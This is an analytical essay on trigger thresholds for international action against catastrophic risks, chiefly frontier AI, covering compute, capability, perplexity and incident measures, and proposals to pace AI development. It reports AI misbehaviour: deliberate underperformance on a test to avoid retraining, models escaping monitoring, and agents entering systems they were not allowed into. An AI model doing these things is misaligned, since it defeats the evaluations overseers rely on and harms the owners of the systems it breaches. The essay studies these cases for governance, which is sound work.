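Rhodes and Kemp note that supervolcanic eruptions are far more frequent than asteroid strikes large enough to cause a global catastrophe, yet asteroids have a warning network with agreed thresholds, and volcanoes don't even have a common alert scale. One reason may be that nobody can stop an eruption. But governments could still store food and plan how to share it, and a trigger could start that work.

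The survey also shows that several dangers would do similar damage. A large asteroid, a supereruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests. A trigger based on the expected loss of food would cover all three, along with any unforeseen danger that had the same effect. For example, governments might agree to share grain reserves and avoid export bans whenever forecasters expected the world harvest to fall by 10 per cent (an illustrative figure) for any reason.

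### Tail risk treaties

Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring tail risk treaties for dangers whose existing treaty does not address the worst cases. Under a tail risk treaty, early-warning signals would trigger much stronger action. They mainly have environmental dangers in mind and do not set out a detailed design.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a partial precedent for a tail risk treaty. Its members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already controls. The vote needs a two-thirds majority overall, and majorities among both developed and developing countries. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification. Members have used this power several times as the science improved. A tail risk treaty would go further by setting both the stronger cuts and the signal that triggers them before anyone knows whether the cuts will be needed.

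Finding a reliable signal is the main scientific problem. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, so their fluctuations grow larger and last longer. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used such signs to estimate that the Atlantic currents that warm Europe would collapse around the middle of this century. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the method was too sensitive to the choice of data, since different records gave dates from 2050 to 8065. Negotiators could not base a formula trigger for expensive action on an estimate that uncertain, though it might justify more monitoring.

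The political problem is that governments would be tempted to break their promise if the signal appeared, because keeping it would then cost far more than the expected cost at signing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stronger cuts would cost $2 trillion and that the signal has a 5 per cent chance of appearing. The expected cost at signing is $100 billion. If the signal appears, the cost becomes the full $2 trillion, and each government again has a reason to let the others pay. The treaty could make the stronger cuts take effect unless members voted to suspend them, an approach modelled on snapback, the procedure that restored sanctions on Iran. That would remove the need for a new agreement, but governments could still ignore the cuts.

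Treaties of this kind are also limited by timing, since they suit responses that work faster than the danger develops. A signal that appears ten years before a tipping point may come too late for emission cuts, which take decades to have their full effect, but it would still leave time to build food reserves or move people away from coasts.

### One trigger or many?

Separate triggers can be much more precise than a general one. Astronomers know what to measure, how long a spacecraft takes to build and whom to notify, but that knowledge would not help a health official. Governments also have more reason to accept a demanding duty when they know what might trigger it. With a general trigger and a strong consequence, they would be committing to act without knowing what might require it, which helps explain why the negotiators cut the platform's powers and then removed the platform.

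False alarms are another reason to limit what a general trigger requires governments to do. Suppose ten dangers each have an alarm that sounds falsely in 5 per cent of years, independently of the others. At least one alarm will sound falsely in about 40 per cent of years. If any alarm could set off the general trigger, governments could meet that often, but they could not close their borders or spend hundreds of billions of dollars as frequently.

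The best argument for a general trigger is that it could cover dangers nobody has planned for. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Such organisms might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, and few governments had considered the danger before. The biological weapons treaty would ban their use as weapons, but no agreement specifies who should call governments together to discuss peaceful research that might be catastrophic. The Emergency Platform would not have filled this gap, because it was meant to respond to shocks, and a warning about something that doesn't yet exist would not count as one.

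A general trigger would be more useful if credible evidence of a future catastrophe could set it off. It could lead to a meeting within days, a duty to share data and the choice of a lead agency, all of which cost little. Governments could then negotiate a separate trigger for the new danger, with its own measurements and stronger responses. Because those negotiations would take time, a general trigger would help most with a danger that gave months or years of warning. For one that spread within days, governments would have to rely on the food stocks, laboratories and communications they already had for other emergencies.

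## AI: what could be measured to set a threshold

A trigger for joint action on AI needs a quantity that people can estimate or count. The main candidates are the probability of harm, the computation used in training, a model's abilities, how well it predicts text, and past incidents.

### Probability and severity of harm

The most direct threshold would state how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, gives as one example a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such a rule more principled than one based on a model's abilities, but harder to apply because estimates of the risk are unreliable. They advise companies to choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which abilities would push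 a model past it, and base decisions mostly on those abilities.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides estimates that could be used to set a threshold. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems, but only to 0.4 per cent if strong safeguards were also in place. If governments accepted a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points, a limit chosen here for illustration, matching the virologists would be a capability threshold, and companies would need the safeguards in place before releasing a model that crossed it.

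Most of the experts expected no model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A threshold based on an ability can therefore work even if forecasters are wrong about when models will reach that ability, but it still depends on their estimate of how much the ability raises the risk.

The idea of setting thresholds by estimated risk has had limited influence so far. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are supposed to define risk tiers by capability, but estimating the risk itself is optional. The safety frameworks that the leading AI companies published in 2024 and 2025 set no maximum probability of catastrophe.

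Laws and company frameworks have been more willing to put numbers on severity:

| Document | Term | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among other harms |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE bill, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
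| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

A tenth of humanity is 16 million times California's figure of 50 people. The low figure is sensible for a law about which risks companies should plan for. However, SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, and only from certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A thousand separate AI-assisted frauds that cost $1 billion in total would not qualify.

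### Training computation

Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will need before they start it. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

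| Rule | Operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The developer had to report to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
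| Draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 10<sup>24</sup> | A ban, with monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that the amount of computation used to train a model tracks the model's abilities and risks, and that regulators don't have to measure it again each time a developer fine-tunes the model. The paper also found that this amount was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it increases tenfold in 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many ordinary models. By mid-2025 developers had trained more than 30 models above the EU's threshold.

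Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let a developer build the same model with less computation. Published estimates of the saving range from about threefold to more than tenfold a year. Suppose a treaty had capped training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The table gives the computation that would have been needed, with the algorithms in use when the treaty was signed, to match the best model allowed in later years:

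| Years after signing | Threefold saving a year | Tenfold saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

To keep the permitted ability constant, negotiators would have to cut the cap by the same factor every year or also limit research on algorithms, as the draft treaty does.

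Recent evidence suggests that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is already too high to identify the most capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were each trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These models included some that had advanced the frontier. If McCandlish counted operations as SB 53 does, the law's definition of a frontier model excludes some of the world's most capable models.

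A model can also become more capable by computing for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a shift towards this method would undermine laws based on the scale of training.

Another option is to cap the total computation a company uses to improve its AI, rather than the amount used for each model. It is difficult to decide what counts, because a company could relabel work on a new model as safety research or product development. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work to one that misses work that improves capabilities. Counting all of a company's computation would be the hardest rule to evade, but it would leave less for safety research.

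### Capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Most of the resulting thresholds describe an ability in words. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" level for self-improvement is more quantitative. AI can reach it by speeding up research so much that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

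Companies test for these abilities with exams, simulated hacking and trials that compare people with and without a model's help. In one Anthropic trial, participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but not that it had done so.

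Several companies have since reached, changed or abandoned a threshold:

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation |
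| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind |

These thresholds led the companies to add safeguards before they had proof of danger. But each company writes its own threshold, tests its own model and can change what happens when the model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The companies did not agree on which abilities to watch. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own.

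The tests also become too easy as models improve. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026 most of the automated tests for this were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. Asking employees is a reasonable stopgap, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty, since they have a stake in the answer.

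### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text kept out of the training data. Developers would measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

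Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct one, takes the natural logarithm and reverses its sign. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. With invented probabilities, and one token for each word, two models might compare as follows:

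| Text so far | Correct next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 50% | 60% |
| I really | like | 80% | 85% |
| I really like | chocolate | 20% | 25% |
| **Log-perplexity** | | **0.84** | **0.69** |

Perplexity is *e* raised to this average, which is 2.3 for model A and 2.0 for model B. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

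OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own unpublished code. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief, the 2022 model GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

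The proposal specifies what to measure, what happens when the limit is reached, and an exit rule. It doesn't set the limit, since Pachocki gives 0.68 to 0.70 only as a forecast, and it doesn't specify who would decide.

There may be little time to settle these points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on only a few models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test data are limited.

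### Different rulers

Comparing companies is harder than tracking one company over time. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's loss curve in his 4 December reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company tests on its own private code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, not the values.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities each assigns to its tokens add up to 9. If one model divides the passage into 10 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other divides it into 13, its log-perplexity is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignores this difference would apply to Anthropic sooner. Dividing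 the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would easily fix this problem. An independent body could also write a shared test and keep it secret.

### Ability added after pretraining

The more serious objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to reason through problems. The perplexity of the original pretrained model doesn't reflect this later training.

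The scale of the omission is clear from capability indices, which combine many tests into one score. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and Anthropic has its own version. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists losses and Anthropic's scores from Kaplan's reply, which the table compares with Epoch AI's scores:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
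| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, their Epoch AI score rose from 126 to 153. A threshold based only on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would have missed nearly all of that progress.

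Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses 19 downloadable reasoning models to estimate how much a perplexity limit might slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models overall. A limit would therefore have cut the rate of progress by about half, plausibly by between a quarter and two thirds. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to the leading companies' models. Under an actual limit, companies would also put more effort into later training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

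Kaplan is worried about that shift because reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", according to the reply quoted in The Rupture Brief. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could use the time to find better training methods. If the limit ended, a company could use those improvements to catch up quickly.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think imperfect limits are better than none and companies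 could improve them over time.

Most of these objections apply to using perplexity as the only measure, which Pachocki did not propose. Pachocki's post itself lists the difficulty of comparing companies and the gains from later training among the challenges. Perplexity could serve as an early warning, because a developer knows it before the later training begins.

### Composite indices

Capability indices do capture later training. They use a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability C together with each test's difficulty D:

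expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

The number *a* measures how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so evaluators can replace tests that have become too easy. Epoch AI's scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The two indices in the table agree to within about 2 points. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because Anthropic's version is based on Epoch AI's method, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

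The scores are also too imprecise for a sharp limit. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162, with a 90 per cent range of 159 to 166. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, so the range covers more than five months of progress. Two companies with the same results could disagree for that long about whether a model had crossed a limit.

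An overall score can also obscure a particular danger, since two models with 150 points may differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses. A composite index is therefore better for deciding which models need close examination than for deciding which are safe. According to oaoage, Kaplan proposes combining overall capability with two more specific measures: a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

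### Incidents

An incident trigger is based on something that has already happened, so no forecast is necessary. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reports inform regulators but don't commit governments to a joint response.

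A severity threshold would overlook some of the most informative incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing most of the work. The attack caused no known deaths and no known damage near $1 billion, but it was strong evidence of what such models could do. SB 53 partly allows for near misses by covering cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk.

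Governments could instead count near misses, but small counts are noisy. Suppose developers report an average of two serious losses of control a year, and five in one year would trigger an emergency meeting. If incidents are independent, chance alone would trigger a meeting in about 5 per cent of years. If the true rate doubled to four, there would still be no meeting in 63 per cent of years. The count would also rise as more people used AI, even if each model became safer. And companies might under-report as the count approached five.

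### Who could check the measurements?

All of these measures, including serious incidents, provide only indirect evidence about a global catastrophe. Test results are also less reliable because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and a document warning that a score above 50 per cent would lead to retraining to remove the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often models deliberately underperform, but a capability threshold creates much the same incentive to do so. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as they approach the 0.68 to 0.70 window.

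A model is probably less likely to underperform deliberately on perplexity, because testers measure it before the later training that teaches the model to pursue goals. The amount of computation used in training doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

| Quantity | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | The reasoning and data behind an estimate, but not whether it is right |
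| Training computation | Company records, compared with the chips and electricity a data centre uses |
| Dangerous abilities | Released models in part; a full check needs a version without safeguards |
| Perplexity | The pretrained model's score on a secret shared test, if the company gives access |
| Composite index | Any released model, using public tests |
| Incidents | Visible harm, but seldom a near miss inside a company |

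Early warning matters most for unreleased models, which outsiders are least able to measure. The charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best released model, according to 机器之心, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to publish the figure.

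## AI: proposals and first steps towards joint international action

No group of governments has agreed to limit AI development once models reach a set level of computation, ability or risk. The closest thing to a joint trigger is an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks did not cover American export controls on AI chips. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the system would cover incidents that threaten national security. Less than a week later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel. They also promised a memorandum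 on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

The two governments describe the channel differently. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but a government that wanted to stay silent about an incident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

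According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents each side must report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

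Two incidents from 2026 show why the missing level matters. In June, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. In July, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The July incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed many people who work on AI. It is unclear whether the United States would have had to tell China about either incident. A channel between two governments also would not warn a third country, such as Australia.

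The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but they have yet to agree on the limits themselves. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dispute over chips continued, and the United States had tightened its export restrictions just before the meeting.

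### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

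Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That would be a tipping point, but the compact as announced sets no trigger for it.

| | US–China channel | Manchester Compact, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Incidents involving either country's models | Risks and incidents, with no agreed measure |
| Level | "Serious", with no definition | Missing |
| Decider | Apparently the government whose model is involved | Missing |
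| Consequence | A prompt warning, with no agreed next step | Disclosure and checks, but no triggered response |
| Exit rule | Missing | Missing |

The channel has the same weakness as the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war, which left each government to decide whether there was anything to discuss. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so it is more likely to produce a statement of principles than a trigger.

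### Acting before there is a trigger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its 2025 draft treaty would ban the largest training runs, those of 10<sup>24</sup> operations or more, as soon as it took effect. A coalition led by the United States and China would also register and monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

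One argument for acting now is that no warning may be clear enough to make governments act together. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), citing a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that fire alarms are useful mainly because they make it socially acceptable to react, and that AI has no equivalent because people can explain away each new advance.

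The July incident supports part of this argument. It was a warning that changed some people's positions, but no government had agreed in advance to act if such an event occurred. A trigger threshold could in principle be the alarm that Yudkowsky thought was missing.

The other argument is that waiting for an undeniable warning may leave too little time to act. If inspections and chip registers take two years to set up, and AI could go from an undeniable warning to a catastrophe in one, a trigger that waits for the warning would start the work a year too late. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States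 is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

An immediate ban needs no trigger level, but it needs a rule for when to lift it. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support. Neither condition has a test, so governments could argue indefinitely about whether they had been met. An immediate ban also requires governments that consider the danger remote to accept its full burden now.

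### Agreeing now to act later

A conditional agreement would avoid some of that cost. Governments that doubt the danger could sign it alongside those that fear AI, because the doubters would expect the costly measures never to be triggered.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a set amount of training computation as a trigger. Above that amount, a developer would have to undergo full audits of its models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposal specifies what to measure, who decides and what action follows, but it leaves the more important threshold, the level of risk that justifies a pause, to the institutes' judgement.

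The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Their 2024 statement from Beijing listed, as red lines, behaviour that no AI system should be capable of, such as improving itself without explicit human approval and help, or carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. A statement from Venice later that year called for emergency agreements under which national authorities would register models, report incidents, set tripwires and prepare contingency plans.

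At the UN on 22 September 2025, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for AI red lines. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but left the choice of lines to them. With less than a month to go, governments have not reached such an agreement.

A red line on self-improvement is hard to draw because the behaviour comes in degrees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that AI companies have used models for years to filter training data and speed up calculations. At the other extreme, a model might build its own successor without human involvement. The Beijing wording permits any improvement a human has approved, so a company could comply by having an employee approve changes that nobody understands.

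Conditional agreements also have the weakness of tail risk treaties. When the warning appears, the country with the best AI has the most to give up, and it may think it is months away from a decisive advantage. Negotiators can reduce, but not remove, the temptation to back out by building the inspection system before the trigger is met.

### Pacing development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The statement asks for the option to slow development but does not call for a slowdown. Using these tools could be the agreed response to a future trigger, whatever quantity the trigger measured.

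In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI had been improving much faster since the summer, largely by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could misbehave together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

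His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

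*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines possible legislation. One of its five principles is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

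Lifland has estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones if the leading companies adopted them. The figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the same model, the six-week postponement causes a delay of only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait as practice but wants much longer ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a critical level, in which case six waits of 14 days would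 add just 12 weeks.

Even so, the 14-day wait is a more complete trigger than anything governments have agreed on for AI. A new model sets it off, the consequence is clear and it ends on a fixed date. Its weaknesses are that the threshold, "advances the frontier", has no numerical definition and that Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets it.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which instead argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) explains that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how far it gets ahead of people. Limiting speed doesn't require agreement on which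 level of capability is dangerous, but AI would still eventually reach that level. Limiting capability addresses the danger more directly, but someone has to choose the limit and measure whether AI has reached it.

Altman and Brockman would let companies pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. They mention perplexity, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, but don't set a level or say who would decide. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since rising limits can still slow a company down, but it would be accurate if the companies themselves decided when to raise them.

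### The case against international limits

The Trump administration wants cooperation on incidents without global regulation. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed such regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

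At home, the administration relies mainly on AI companies to regulate themselves. In September 2026, Trump and six of these companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

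There is a serious case against international limits on AI. If the United States obeyed a limit and China secretly broke it, the result could be worse than an open race, because the country that cheated would have the most powerful AI. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then violated it with a vast secret programme for almost two decades. A country with a clear lead can also use some of that time for safety work, which it could not do if its rival caught up.

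Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose a one-year slowdown led to 2 million deaths that earlier cures would have prevented (a hypothetical figure). By the cost-loss rule, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points, counting only people alive today. People who fear AI think it would cut the risk by far more than that. But an American slowdown might hardly reduce the risk if China didn't slow down too.

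Supporters of AI limits can also cite the Soviet example. The 1972 treaty had no inspections, so they can argue that governments should develop a way to detect violations before they rely on a treaty.

### Could anyone verify compliance?

Large training runs are hard to hide. Performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100 chips, which would use around 40 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size. Performing 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, in the same time takes only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, roughly the power used by a few hundred American homes. Lower limits are therefore harder to verify, and negotiators would have to keep lowering them as algorithms improve.

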